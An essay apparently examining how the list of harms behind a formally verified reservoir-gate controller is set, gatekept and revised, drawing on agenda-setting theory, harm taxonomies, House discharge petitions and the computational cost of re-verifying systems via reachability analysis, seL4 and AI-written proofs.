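Discussion can help before anyone writes the rule. In *Realms of Value* (2006), Trainor argues that people in a conflict over a national monument in Utah expressed values in distinct ways that did not reduce to one another. She proposes discussion to take account of these values without a common measure, but acknowledges that it has theoretical and practical difficulties. At the reservoir, discussion might reveal that the two families could hold their ceremonies on different days. It might also end in disagreement, and someone would still have to give the controller an instruction.

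Sometimes nobody has a name for the harm. Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where people can't understand an important experience, or explain it to others, because people like them had too little part in shaping the shared concepts. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed. In the 1970s, Carmita Wood left a university job to escape a professor's advances. She struggled to explain on a benefits form why she had left, and her claim failed. A maintainer could make the same mistake by rejecting any petition that fits no category. It would do better to keep such petitions together, so that later readers might notice a pattern and petitioners could find one another.

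Fricker's idea fits the Yavapai only in part. They could explain what the land meant, and the problem was mainly that the planners had no place for the explanation. But Espeland found that years of defending the land made residents more articulate about their attachment to it. A petitioner's first account of a harm may therefore be far from their best, so a rejection should not prevent a second attempt.

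Specifying other harms can disclose information that puts people or places at risk. A published entry that locates a burial ground may attract looters. A lender that recorded applicants' caste to check for exclusion would expose what some of them take care to hide. The ceremony rule reveals less because it gives no reason for the closure, but if the gates stay shut for the same two days every year, anyone with the public gate logs can guess when people gather. The operator could add nine false closures, which would cut the odds of a correct guess to one in ten but might mean giving up ten times as much water.

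The maintainer could also publish a rule and keep its reasons confidential. Others in the valley then couldn't judge whether the rule was justified, and an operator might use the same secrecy to protect a rule that served only the operator. An independent reviewer could read the confidential reasons, if the families trusted them. So public versions, one of the three parts of the reply, can't apply in full to every entry.

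The hardest harm to accommodate is being governed by the model. *Bureaucratizing Democracy, Democratizing Bureaucracy* (2000) finds that the bureau's decision models brought more groups into its decisions but strictly controlled how they could express their values, which some felt misrepresented them. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a critique of many such exercises, Lohmann (1997) argues that political difficulties multiply as the analysis becomes more like an algorithm. A verified controller is fully algorithmic. Adding a variable for "being governed by this system" would be pointless, because every version of the controller would cause that harm.

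### Ways to protect people without a number

One option is an absolute constraint, like the ceremony rule. It works best when it forbids something the controller does and rarely conflicts with other absolute rules. Suppose the reservoir has only 10 million cubic metres of space when the storm arrives. It will fill in about 28 hours, when the ceremony still has 20 hours left, and after that no controller can keep both the gates shut and the lakeside houses dry. The maintainer can rank homes above the ceremony and the ceremony above water sales, but under a strict ranking even a tiny risk to the homes would override any number of ceremonies. Powerful groups can also ask for absolute rules. If one protected the water company's reserve, the families' rule might never take effect.

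A veto leaves the decision with people instead of fixing it in advance. The families could have the right to block any new controller without giving a reason that fits the list. But somebody has to decide who speaks for them. At Fort McDowell, 57 of the 201 voters in 1976 were willing to sell, and a veto held by the community would have overruled them. If most voters had been willing to sell, the same veto would not have protected those who weren't. A community under financial pressure may also sell its veto. And a right to block changes does not stop harm the present controller already causes, unless it includes the right to have that controller switched off.

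The controller could instead hand certain decisions to a person. Near the time of the ceremony, it would ask before opening the gates. The verifier would then have to prove that the reservoir stays safe while the controller waits. In the storm described above, the controller could wait at most 28 hours. The choice of person matters as much as the time. An engineer who works for the operator would probably see the matter much as the operator does. Watt's decision shows what a human can add, since he acted on a reason that the Yavapai had refused to let the planners weigh. But Watt had spent a day with the families at Fort McDowell that September, and an engineer on night duty will not have done that.

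The last option is to keep the system out. The operator could run the gates by hand for the whole season, or the maintainer could rule that no automated controller may operate on that stretch of river. This is the only remedy that meets the objection of people who don't want to be governed by the model. It doesn't guarantee them better treatment, because a human operator can also flood the gravel bar and may have no written rule against it. It can also move the harm elsewhere. After Orme, the government raised one dam and built another in a different place, and Cooper argues that the same view of water reappeared there. A controller barred from one valley could likewise shift its releases to the next.

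Keeping the system out also requires a record of the refusal. Without one, an engineer cannot tell from the model whether a community refused to be modelled or was overlooked, as the Yavapai were for the first 30 years of the dam's planning. An engineer who finds no entry for the families may conclude that there is nothing there to harm. The list should therefore include who refused, when, and which decisions the controller may not make as a result.

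## Does the first list keep its hold when anyone can propose changes?

People who are free to propose changes to a list of harms may still have no say over which proposals get discussed. A maintainer who expects a discussion to end badly can avoid starting it, so a list may stay unchanged for years even though most people want it changed. Other lists last without anyone defending them, because researchers mostly measure the harms already listed and people writing new lists borrow from old ones.

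Rules can weaken both effects. But the most obvious rule, a vote that the maintainer can't block, helps a neglected group only when most other people agree with that group.

### Keeping a question off the agenda

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that scholars had noticed only one of two "faces" of power. Scholars recorded who won fights over decisions but overlooked the power to confine decisions to safe subjects, so that threatening questions never come up. Someone who studied the votes of a dam's board would find no conflict over fish if the board had never voted on the subject.

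Later research supports the idea. *Interest Group Influence and the Two Faces of Power* (Finger, 2019) found that the ability of teachers' unions in American states to set the agenda was more closely related to policy outcomes than their engagement with legislators was. A record of the petitions a maintainer has decided could likewise miss much of the maintainer's influence, so the maintainer should also publish the petitions it has not yet taken up.

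*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. The difference matters here because an appeal body can overrule a maintainer who blocks petitions, but it has no decision to overrule when the bias comes from the community's habits.

### A maintainer who never opens the question

Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay analysed how such a gatekeeper chooses in 1983. To apply their reasoning to the reservoir, suppose the valley's residents disagree about how strictly the list should limit fish stranding, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (gates that hardly move). The current list is at 2, the maintainer would like 3, and the median resident wants 5. Everyone prefers whichever outcome is closer to their own favourite. The maintainer decides whether to open the question, but once it does, residents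 can amend any proposal and decide by majority vote.

An open vote ends at 5, because everyone who wants 5 or more would oppose a lower number and everyone who wants 5 or less would oppose a higher one. The maintainer wants 3, which is closer to the current 2 than to 5, so it never opens the question. The list stays at 2, although the maintainer and most residents would prefer 3.

If the list stands at *q*, the maintainer opens the question only when

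|*q* − 3| > |5 − 3| = 2,

that is, when *q* is below 1 or above 5. Oddly, a list at 0.5 would move all the way to 5, while a list at 2 would not move at all. A very bad first list can be easier to correct than a mediocre one.

Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Where the list ends up |
|---|---|
| The maintainer decides whether residents may vote | 2 |
| The maintainer makes one offer, which residents accept or reject | 3 |
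| Residents vote, and the maintainer can veto the result | Just under 4 |
| Enough signatures force a vote, and the maintainer has no veto | 5 |
| A petition lapses if the maintainer misses a deadline | 2 |
| A petition goes to a vote if the maintainer refuses it or misses a deadline | 5 |

If the maintainer can veto the final result, it would accept anything between 2 and 4, so residents who understand this choose the strictest limit it will accept. Both the maintainer and most residents then do better than under the present list. A maintainer should therefore be willing to trade its power to block discussion for the power to reject the result.

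But a final veto can also defeat a forced vote. If the residents insisted on 5, the maintainer would reject it, and the list would return to 2. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, used this logic to explain why members of the US House of Representatives seldom forced bills out of committee. If 218 of the 435 members sign a discharge petition, they can bring a bill to a vote against their leaders' wishes. But members of the bypassed committee usually represented the House in later negotiations with the Senate, and they could still kill the bill there.

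ABC Audio's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) explains that a discharge petition with enough signatures must wait at least seven legislative days. A signer can then call for action, and the speaker has two legislative days to respond. But fewer than 4 per cent of petitions since 1935 have collected enough signatures, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership*.

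Petitions have recently succeeded more often. Michigan Public's *A once rare legislative tool is causing headaches for Mike Johnson* (2026) reports that seven reached 218 signatures between 2023 and January 2026, as many as in the previous four decades. The majority party's lead was so small that a few rebels were enough. But the Washington Examiner counted 23 petitions in the current Congress, of which eight reached the threshold, six led to measures that passed the House, and only one of those became law. The Senate and the president can still stop the other five. Michigan Public also reports that House leaders have considered making petitions harder to use, so whoever maintains a specification should not control the rules for bypassing them.

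Gatekeeping is difficult to show because researchers usually can't tell where existing policy stands on questions that never reach a vote. Thieme, in *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, got around this by using records from Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin, which include organisations' positions on bills that never reached the floor. Thieme found substantial evidence of gatekeeping, some of it by parties. Maintainers may behave differently. The EPA kept the question of 1-bromopropane closed for more than four years while it decided whether the petitions were complete, but overwork could explain the delay as well as strategy could.

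The model also simplifies by treating one issue at a time. Shepsle and Weingast point out that when several issues are open together, almost any outcome is possible. A maintainer who would accept a stricter fish rule might refuse to discuss it for fear that somebody would add an amendment changing the drinking-water reserve. Limiting each petition to one entry would remove much of that fear.

More seriously, these rules give residents what the majority wants. If the median resident wanted 1 instead of 5, a forced vote would loosen the limit, and the fishing families would be better off if the maintainer kept the question closed. The exclusion critique is mostly about people who are outnumbered. They need a route to an independent body that must decide on the evidence and give reasons, and a vote of the whole valley is a poor substitute for that.

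### Measuring what is already listed

Even a maintainer who reconsiders every question needs evidence, and evidence tends to build up around existing entries. At the reservoir, a gauge records every flood, but somebody has to walk the side channels to find dead fish. Suppose there are 2 floods and 40 fish strandings in ten years, and people report one stranding in 20. The records will then contain two of each, and a maintainer who relies on them will think the two harms are equally common.

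Chemists have measured a similar imbalance in their work. Muir, Getzinger and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?*, searched about 50 years of scientific papers. They found 19,776 substances that researchers had analysed as possible pollutants, out of about 350,000 that companies have registered for production and use. The 100 most reported substances made up 22 per cent of reports in 1966 and 37 per cent in 2016.

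Chemicals on known lists, together with their close relatives and breakdown products, made up 71 per cent of the substances but about 92 per cent of the reports. On average, each had roughly four and a half times as many reports as the other substances. This doesn't prove that listing causes measurement. Muir and colleagues used recent lists, and some chemicals are on them because scientists had already found them in the environment. The search also counted many biomedical studies unrelated to pollution.

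Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011) compared research before and after an official request in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*. In 2006 the EPA named 13 widely produced chemicals as high priorities for study. Across 78 journals between 2000 and 2009, those chemicals had 352 mentions in total, compared with 9,573 for copper alone, and five had none. Mentions of the 13 rose only from about 36 per year before the announcement to 39 per year after it, although one of them, triclocarban, attracted much more research.

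Putting a harm on an official list of research priorities may not produce any data, so a maintainer who lists stranding as "needs study" should also pay for the study.

Grandjean and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because laboratories already own instruments that measure metals cheaply, and because thesis advisers who have studied metals steer their students towards metals. Similarly, Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a book about classifications such as the international list of diseases, how people build categories into forms, software and jobs, which must then change whenever a category does. Engineers who have spent years verifying limits on water levels will have the tools and training to verify another, but perhaps none for verifying effects on fish.

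The law can reinforce these habits. American water utilities generally don't have to test for contaminants that lack an enforceable standard, according to *Addressing contaminants of emerging concern in the United States public water systems*. *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* argues that REACH's one-tonne threshold leaves European policymakers unaware of where and how companies use chemicals in smaller amounts, and proposes a basic duty to report them.

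Chemists can partly avoid the problem by searching a sample for many suspected substances instead of a fixed few. *Identification of Pesticide Transformation Products in Surface Water Using Suspect Screening* confirmed 11 pesticide breakdown products that national monitoring missed, some at higher concentrations than the pesticides they came from.

No instrument can scan a valley for unlisted harms in this way. A verified controller may also log only the variables in its world model, and nobody can find dead fish in a record of water levels. Because later petitioners can't go back and take missing measurements, the operator should collect some data that the current specification does not need, such as water temperature and photographs of the side channels.

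### Borrowed lists and first drafts

People who write a new list of harms usually start from earlier ones. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents. They started with categories that combined two earlier lists of harms, and took their privacy categories from a third. They finished with 41 harms and described only one as new. It covers AI-generated material that swamps a place meant for human work, which led some magazines to close their online submissions.

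This could mean that the earlier lists were nearly complete, or that people who sort incidents with a ready-made list mostly notice what is on it. To find out, a second team would have to classify the same incidents without seeing the categories.

Two features of the method would have made the harm at the reservoir hard to see. In the incident databases, an incident is a single event, so, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the databases are unlikely to include harms that build up over time, like a declining catch. The researchers also recorded at most two harms per incident and judged severity partly by the size of the group affected, so they could leave out a harm to a few dozen families in favor of a harm to a whole town.

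But researchers sometimes revise borrowed categories that don't fit the evidence. Li and colleagues started with a list of engineering failures to classify the causes of harm. So many incidents arose from the way people used AI that the researchers added a group of causes for this, and it became the largest. They had a large body of evidence that plainly did not fit the starting list, while an outsider with three photographs of dead fish has much less evidence to support a change.

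*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) keeps part of its list fixed. It groups 66 types of harm into 11 categories, and the categories into two domains, one for harms to individual people and one for harms to everything else, including ecosystems and institutions. Users can add finer subdivisions, but the upper levels are "intentionally stable". At the reservoir, the families' lost income would fall in the first domain and the dead fish in the second, with nothing to show that the fish deaths caused the lost income. Adding subdivisions could not fix this, because the split is at the top level.

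Khan and Prithula tested each category by asking whether removing it would make some harm impossible to express. This test can reveal an unnecessary category but not a missing one. They also report that their list could cover more than 1,500 AI incidents, and that they tested it against harms from 16 works of science fiction. But a broad heading can cover almost anything. "Harm to Animals" would include stranded fish, for example, but it doesn't give a verifier a limit on how fast the river may fall.

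A maintainer could therefore close the families' petition as a duplicate of an existing entry. If the variable behind "Harm to Animals" counted only animals that drown in the reservoir, the controller would still pass. Before rejecting a petition as a duplicate, the maintainer should have to show that the existing variable would have registered the reported event.

Experiments also suggest that people overlook what a first draft leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When major causes were missing, people should have added their share to the branch for "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. People also gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches, so a list with ten entries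 for flooding and one for fish could make the fish seem less important.

Judging a finished diagram differs from spending weeks building a model as a group. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned some modelling groups to start from a modeller's draft and others from a blank sheet. The residents' group at Pickering did get the scientists to abandon their original model, but a single group can't show how often that would happen. A simple precaution is to have participants write down their own concerns before they see the draft. The group can still use the draft afterwards, and can see what it lacks.

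### Why a list should not change too easily

Stable categories let people compare one year with another. If the maintainer lowers the rate of fall that counts as dangerous from 10 centimetres an hour to 5, recorded strandings may double even though no more fish have died. Statisticians handle this problem in death records by coding the same deaths under both the old and new classifications. A maintainer could likewise calculate both the old and new harm variables for a few seasons.

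A list that any majority could reopen at any time might also never settle. Suppose the fishing families, the farmers and the water company have equal votes on how to share 100 units of water:

1. The families and the farmers agree to take 50 each, which leaves the company with none.
2. The company offers the farmers 60 and keeps 40, so both gain and outvote the families.
3. The families offer the company 50 and take 50, so both gain and outvote the farmers.

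The farmers can now make a counteroffer, and the bargaining can continue without end. Shepsle and Weingast note that in models with several issues, some majority can almost always find an alternative it prefers. For a verified system, each new version could require another proof, so some limit on reopening settled questions is reasonable. The maintainer could, for example, refuse to reconsider a decision for two years unless the petitioner brought new evidence.

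A proof depends on the harm variables and the limits on them, so it stays valid if the maintainer moves an entry from one heading to another. The top-level headings could therefore change without invalidating any certificate, as long as identifiers are permanent and old versions stay readable.

### Ways to loosen the first list's hold

One remedy is to have the list expire unless residents vote on a new one. In the gatekeeping model, the maintainer would then call the vote, because a vote that ends at 5 is only 2 away from what the maintainer wants, while refusing a vote would leave no limit, which is 3 away.

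But an operator who wanted no limit could try to obstruct the renewal, and small groups would have to defend their entries again every few years. It would be safer to let the controller's permission expire while the existing protections stay in force. The operator would then have a reason to get the review finished on time.

Another remedy is to review the whole list from scratch, but this can easily become a formality. The US Department of Agriculture once tried to build its annual budget from nothing instead of adjusting the previous year's. Aaron Wildavsky and Arthur Hammann found that this took a lot of work and changed very little. Officials who know the old list well are likely to write most of it again.

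A maintainer could instead ask a separate group, whose members have not seen the list, to write their own. Comparing the two lists would also give a rough idea of how many harms both groups had missed. If one list has *n*₁ harms, the other has *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, an estimate of the total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the official list has 20 harms, a new list has 15, and they share 12, the estimate is 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about 2 are probably missing from both. If the second group had copied all 15 of its harms from the official list, the estimate would have been 20, and the official list would have looked complete.

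The estimate is probably too low even when the groups work separately, because some harms are hard for anyone to see. The estimate would be more useful if the second group included people who live with the system, since they are less likely to miss the same harms as the engineers.

An "other harms" category is easy to add, though Khan and Prithula's table has an "other" category only for types of victim. The experiment with the car diagram suggests that people put too little into such a category, and a verifier can't check a system against "other", so the category needs duties attached. For example, the rules could require the operator to preserve its logs when someone reports an unlisted harm. After three similar reports, they could require the maintainer to commission measurements or publish its reasons for refusing. Similarly, under the Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule, the US EPA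 makes drinking-water utilities test for selected substances that have no standard yet.

The maintainer could also hand some control of the agenda to randomly chosen citizens. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council has chosen topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament has to respond to their recommendations. Panel members would have less reason than a maintainer to keep a question closed, but they might never have heard of the fish. If 25 of a valley's 10,000 residents fish the side channels, a random panel of 24 has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With a new panel every 18 months, the average wait for a panel that included one would be about 26 years.

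The panel would help the families more if it read every petition that the maintainer had refused or left waiting, and could send any of them to an independent body for a decision. Its members would only have to agree that the families deserved an answer, without settling on a limit for the gates. 25 people are much more likely to win that agreement than a vote of the whole valley.

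## What does it cost to verify a system again after a harm is added?

Adding a harm to the reservoir's list could take a few seconds of computing or several years of work. The time needed depends more on how the harm connects to the variables already in the model than on how serious it is. Faster hardware and AI-written proofs are speeding up the mathematics, but they do little to shorten the wait for evidence that the new part of the model matches the real river.

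### Three ways a new harm can connect to the model

The engineers' model contains the water level, the inflow and the gate position, and the verifier has already proved that the controller keeps homes dry. Suppose the maintainer now adds a cap on how fast the gates may close. The verifier can calculate the closing speed from the gate positions already in the model. The flood proof still holds because neither the model nor the controller has changed, so the verifier only has to check the cap.

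Other harms need a new variable. Water from deep behind a dam can be cold enough to stop fish from breeding downstream, so modellers might add the river's temperature. Temperature depends on the water level and the gates but doesn't affect either, so the flood proof still holds here too, although the new check has to run on a model with four variables. The full version of the stranding variable is similar, because the model has to store the river's level from the previous hour.

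Verifying a system again takes the most work when the added harm changes how the existing variables behave. Suppose farmers who pump water from the reservoir ask the maintainer to list crop losses as a harm. How much they pump depends on the water level, and their pumping lowers it. The original model left pumping out, so the flood proof applies to a reservoir that loses water only through its gates.

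| New harm | Old proofs | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Gates that close too fast | Stand | One check on the existing model |
| Cold water downstream | Stand | One check on a larger model |
| Crop losses, with farmers who respond to the water level | No longer apply as they are | Every check, on a larger model |

A harm can move down this table. If the operator gives a new controller a thermometer, the gates will respond to temperature, so temperature will affect the water level.

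If the existing controller fails any of the new checks, the operator has to change it. Proofs about the old controller don't cover its replacement, so even adding a simple cap on closing speed can mean checking every harm on the list again.

### Why a fourth variable multiplies the work

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a common way to verify physical systems such as aircraft and robots. It works backwards from failure to find every state from which the worst possible disturbance could make the system fail, whatever the controller does. At the reservoir, one such state might be a nearly full lake with a storm on the way and gates that take an hour to open.

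The standard method divides the range of each variable into grid points and solves an equation at every combination of them. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call the resulting exponential growth in computation the method's main challenge. With 100 points per variable, three variables make 10⁶ states and a fourth makes 10⁸. If the time needed grows in proportion, and three variables take a minute, the costs are as follows:

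| Variables | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1 minute |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | About a week |
| 6 | 10¹² | Nearly two years |

In 2015, problems with about five variables were intractable, according to *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015). Computers have since become much faster. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) reports solving a three-variable problem with 101 points per variable in about 0.1 seconds on one workstation graphics card. A four-variable problem took 0.016 seconds with 31 points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51. If the time keeps growing at that rate, the four-variable problem would take about 8 seconds with 101 points per variable, or longer once the grid outgrows the card's fastest memory.

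Those problems involved vehicles chasing each other, and a reservoir's equations might take longer to solve. But a gate controller that acts once an hour could wait much longer than 8 seconds, so adding temperature to the three-variable model should be practical. With a fifth variable, though, the grid would take up about 40 gigabytes at the precision Weekly and Bayen used, twice the memory of their card. They acknowledge that exponential scaling is "unchanged by this work".

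A long list of harms can be split across separate models. If ten new harms each need one variable that nothing else depends on, a single model would have 13 variables and 10²⁶ states, while ten separate four-variable models would have a manageable 10⁹ states in total.

Chen, Herbert and colleagues give the conditions under which such splitting is exact in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016). They divide a system into "self-contained subsystems", which may share variables, but each subsystem's behaviour depends only on its own variables. Level, inflow and gates form one subsystem, and those three plus temperature form another. In a test with a simple car model and 251 points per variable, the full three-variable calculation took about 80 minutes. Two calculations with two variables each took about 30 seconds apiece, and Chen and colleagues could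 not distinguish their results from those of the full calculation.

Splitting the problem by harm is less useful for designing a controller than for checking one. The fish rule and the drinking-water reserve can conflict, so separate calculations could each find a safe way to move the gates even when no single movement satisfies both. Chen and colleagues note that when subsystems share a control, the action that suits one may not suit the other. An existing controller makes only one choice in each situation, so the verifier can check that choice against each harm separately. An operator who needs a new controller may have to solve the larger joint problem.

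### When the people in the model respond

Verifying the system again in the farmers' case can take less work than it seems if the original proof allowed for a wide range of conditions. Engineers often write a proof as an assume-guarantee contract, which states what one component guarantees as long as its surroundings stay within certain limits. The reservoir's contract might guarantee that homes stay dry as long as the inflow is between 0 and 110 cubic metres a second, where the upper limit is the worst storm on record plus a 10 per cent margin.

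Suppose the farmers can pump out up to 5 cubic metres a second, and in wet weather their drains return up to 5. The net inflow then ranges from −5 to 105. The contract covers the upper end, although the drains use up half the margin for storms worse than any on record. It doesn't cover the lower end, so somebody has to prove that the controller still protects the homes there. A neural network trained without pumping could behave oddly when the lake falls for no apparent reason. The proof for the drinking-water reserve also has to be redone, because low inflow endangers the reserve.

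Bansal and colleagues describe a similar technique in which analysts shrink a model by treating some of its variables as disturbances that could take any value within limits. The guarantee still holds, but it becomes more pessimistic. For a 30-day drought, the check would have to cover the case in which the farmers pump without stopping and take almost 13 million cubic metres. If they actually pump for eight hours a day, they take about 4.3 million. The controller might therefore fail the check even though the reserve is safe, and the operator would have to hold back water unnecessarily or pay for a detailed model of the farmers.

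A contract also needs monitoring, because the guarantee lapses if the farmers buy bigger pumps. The first engineers could make later additions easier to verify by proving their contract for a wider range than they expect to need, though they would give up some water.

### A fifth harm leaves less risk for the other four

Some old proofs can become too weak even though nothing they describe has changed. Suppose the specification limits the total probability of any listed harm to 1 in 10,000 a year, and the maintainer divides this equally among four harms, so each is allowed at most 2.5 in 100,000. Adding a fifth harm cuts each share to 2 in 100,000. If the verifier had proved a limit of 2.3 in 100,000 for flooding, the proof would still be correct, but it would no longer be enough to show that the controller meets the specification.

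The extra work depends on how the verifier reached its figure. If *n* independent random simulations produce no instance of a harm, the verifier can be about 95 per cent confident that the harm's probability is below 3/*n*. Lowering the limit from 2.5 to 2 in 100,000 therefore raises the number of harm-free runs needed from about 120,000 to about 150,000, and the additional 30,000 may take little extra compute. A mathematical proof that can only establish a limit of 2.3 in 100,000 might need a new method to reach 2 in 100,000.

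Equal shares are simple but often wasteful. If the verifier has proved limits of 2.3, 2, 1 and 0.5 in 100,000 for the four old harms, they add up to 5.8, so the maintainer could give the new harm the remaining 4.2 and keep every old proof. It could also raise the total to 1.25 in 10,000, but that would weaken the guarantee for the whole valley.

### Attaching the proof to a filter

An operator who verifies a safety filter instead of the AI itself can retrain the AI as often as needed without redoing every proof, because the guarantee depends on the filter. Weekly and Bayen describe such a filter, which works much like ARIA's gatekeepers and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

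When the maintainer adds a harm, the operator has to recompute the filter. The filter has to choose one gate movement that is acceptable for every harm at once, so the harms must be analyzed together, which separate models avoided. A filter that protects homes, water temperature and side channels would need at least five variables. An operator who expects to retrain the controller often and add harms rarely would probably prefer a filter. One who expects a long list of harms might prefer separate proofs about a controller that seldom changes.

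### What changes to a verified system have cost

The best-known record of how much work verification takes comes from seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other software can do with a computer. The proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 9,000 lines of code, but about nine of those years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Verification seems to have improved security. Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

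In their 2009 paper on the kernel, Gerwin Klein and colleagues also described what it cost to verify it again after changes:

| Change to seL4 | Effort to verify it again |
|---|---|
| Small improvements in one place | Low, and roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new command that bundles several existing ones | Less than one person-week |
| Support for interrupts and a new way to manage memory | 1.5 to 2 person-years, or about 32 per cent of the earlier proof effort |
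| Single-use permissions for replying to messages | About one person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort |

The reply permissions changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but they took a lot of work to verify because they broke rules about permissions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. The farmers' pumping at the reservoir could have the same effect, since it adds only one term to one equation, but every proof uses that equation.

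Unlike those changes to the software, a new harm starts as a change to the specification. After proving that the kernel's code did what its specification required, the seL4 team also proved security properties, building on the first proof instead of starting again. Proving a new requirement can therefore take much less work than the first proof, provided the system already meets it.

A proof's length also depends on how people state the property. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large projects, with about 215,000 lines of proof. The size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the formal statement it proved. The same research group had earlier found that effort grows in proportion to proof size, so a statement twice as long should take about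 four times the effort.

Matichuk and colleagues' finding that proof effort grows roughly with the square of a statement's length favours keeping harms separate. Suppose each harm takes one unit of formal text. Four separate proofs take 4 units of effort, and adding a fifth raises the total by 25 per cent, to 5. If engineers write all the harms as one long statement, the effort rises by 56 per cent, from 16 units to 25. The blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) applies the finding to the size of a whole specification, which would mean that every long list of harms takes a lot of effort to verify. But Matichuk and colleagues compared individual properties, so their result doesn't show that a list of short, independent entries has the same problem. Their result also concerns proofs that people write with a computer's help, so it is of little use for predicting the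 computation needed for grid calculations, which depends on the number of variables.

*Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, reports that formal methods were cost-effective for two companies that used them in place of some tests on aircraft software, because they saved time on work that had to be repeated. Moy worked for a firm that sells verification tools, and several co-authors worked for aircraft makers, so they had reasons to present the results favourably. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a computer can rerun an old proof overnight after a small change, while people may have to repeat a physical test by hand.

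Verification remains unusual in ordinary software, however. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The researchers attribute the limited use of such tools to the effort involved, even though the tools automate much of the proof.

### What is making re-verification cheaper

When a definition changes, proofs that use it can fail even though the facts they established are still true. Proof-repair tools try to fix these proofs automatically. Talia Ringer and colleagues described one in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (2021), which rewrites old proofs when the old and new definitions carry equivalent information. This would help a maintainer reorganise the list or store water levels in a different format. A new harm usually adds information that the old definitions lacked, so people or other tools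 would have to do more of the repair.

Engineers can also reuse earlier verification work when a neural network changes slightly. A verifier often proves a property by dividing the network's possible inputs into smaller regions until it can prove the property for each one. Shubham Ugare and colleagues showed in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) that a verifier can save those divisions and start from them when it checks the changed network. This made verification about 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Those networks had changed only a little, whereas an operator that retrains a gate controller to protect fish may end up with a very different network, for which the old divisions would be less useful.

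When a model has too many variables for a grid, researchers train neural networks to estimate which states are safe. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) did this for problems with up to 80 variables. These estimates can be wrong, and they have weaker numerical guarantees than grid methods. Feng and colleagues had to add a training penalty to discourage the network from labelling dangerous states as safe.

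Statistical tests can restore part of the guarantee. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, trained a network on many arrangements of obstacles so that it could update a simulated robot's safe states in real time when the obstacles moved. A separate procedure then tested the result and gave a probabilistic guarantee. A similar network might adjust quickly if the maintainer changed the limit on a harm covered in its training. A new kind of harm, such as cold water, would require a new model and new training.

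At ARIA, Ammann plans to save work by rechecking only what each addition affects. In her design, a database would store models together with their proofs, accept a change only if it comes with any proof it requires, and add new facts without checking everything again. It would also store certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For the reservoir, a certificate might assign a number to each state, with positive numbers for every flooded state and a proof that the controller can never move the reservoir from a state with a negative number to one with a positive number. If the model changed, the verifier could test the old certificate first and search for a new one only if the old one failed. ARIA has yet to show how much work this would save on a real physical system.

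AI can also write the proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs and prove that they met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, three languages for verified programming. On a narrower test of writing proofs in Dafny, success had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. These problems were mostly small and self-contained, without the tangle of shared rules that made seL4's reply permissions laborious to verify. But models have kept improving, and a small proof checker can reject faulty proofs, so the operator doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote them.

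People have to trust the checking software. Weekly and Bayen used Claude, an AI model, to help write their fast solver. They compared the solver's results with those of an established program on eight test problems and reran every measurement themselves. They warn that the lower precision needed for high speed may misclassify some states near the boundary between safe and unsafe. In their four-variable tests this affected up to 0.1 per cent of states, which would be 100,000 states on a grid of 10⁸. A careful operator would treat that whole boundary region as unsafe.

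Making each proof easier to produce may not reduce the total work of verification, because AI also makes software easier to change. Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a task that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If an operator produces a new controller every week instead of every five years, it will need many more proofs.

### Checking the model against the river

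A proof about cold water is only as reliable as the equation that predicts the river's temperature. Testing that equation requires measuring the river over time. Hourly measurements would produce 8,760 readings a year, but most would come from ordinary days. If a storm large enough to test the controller comes once in ten years on average, three years of readings have only about a 27 per cent chance of including one.

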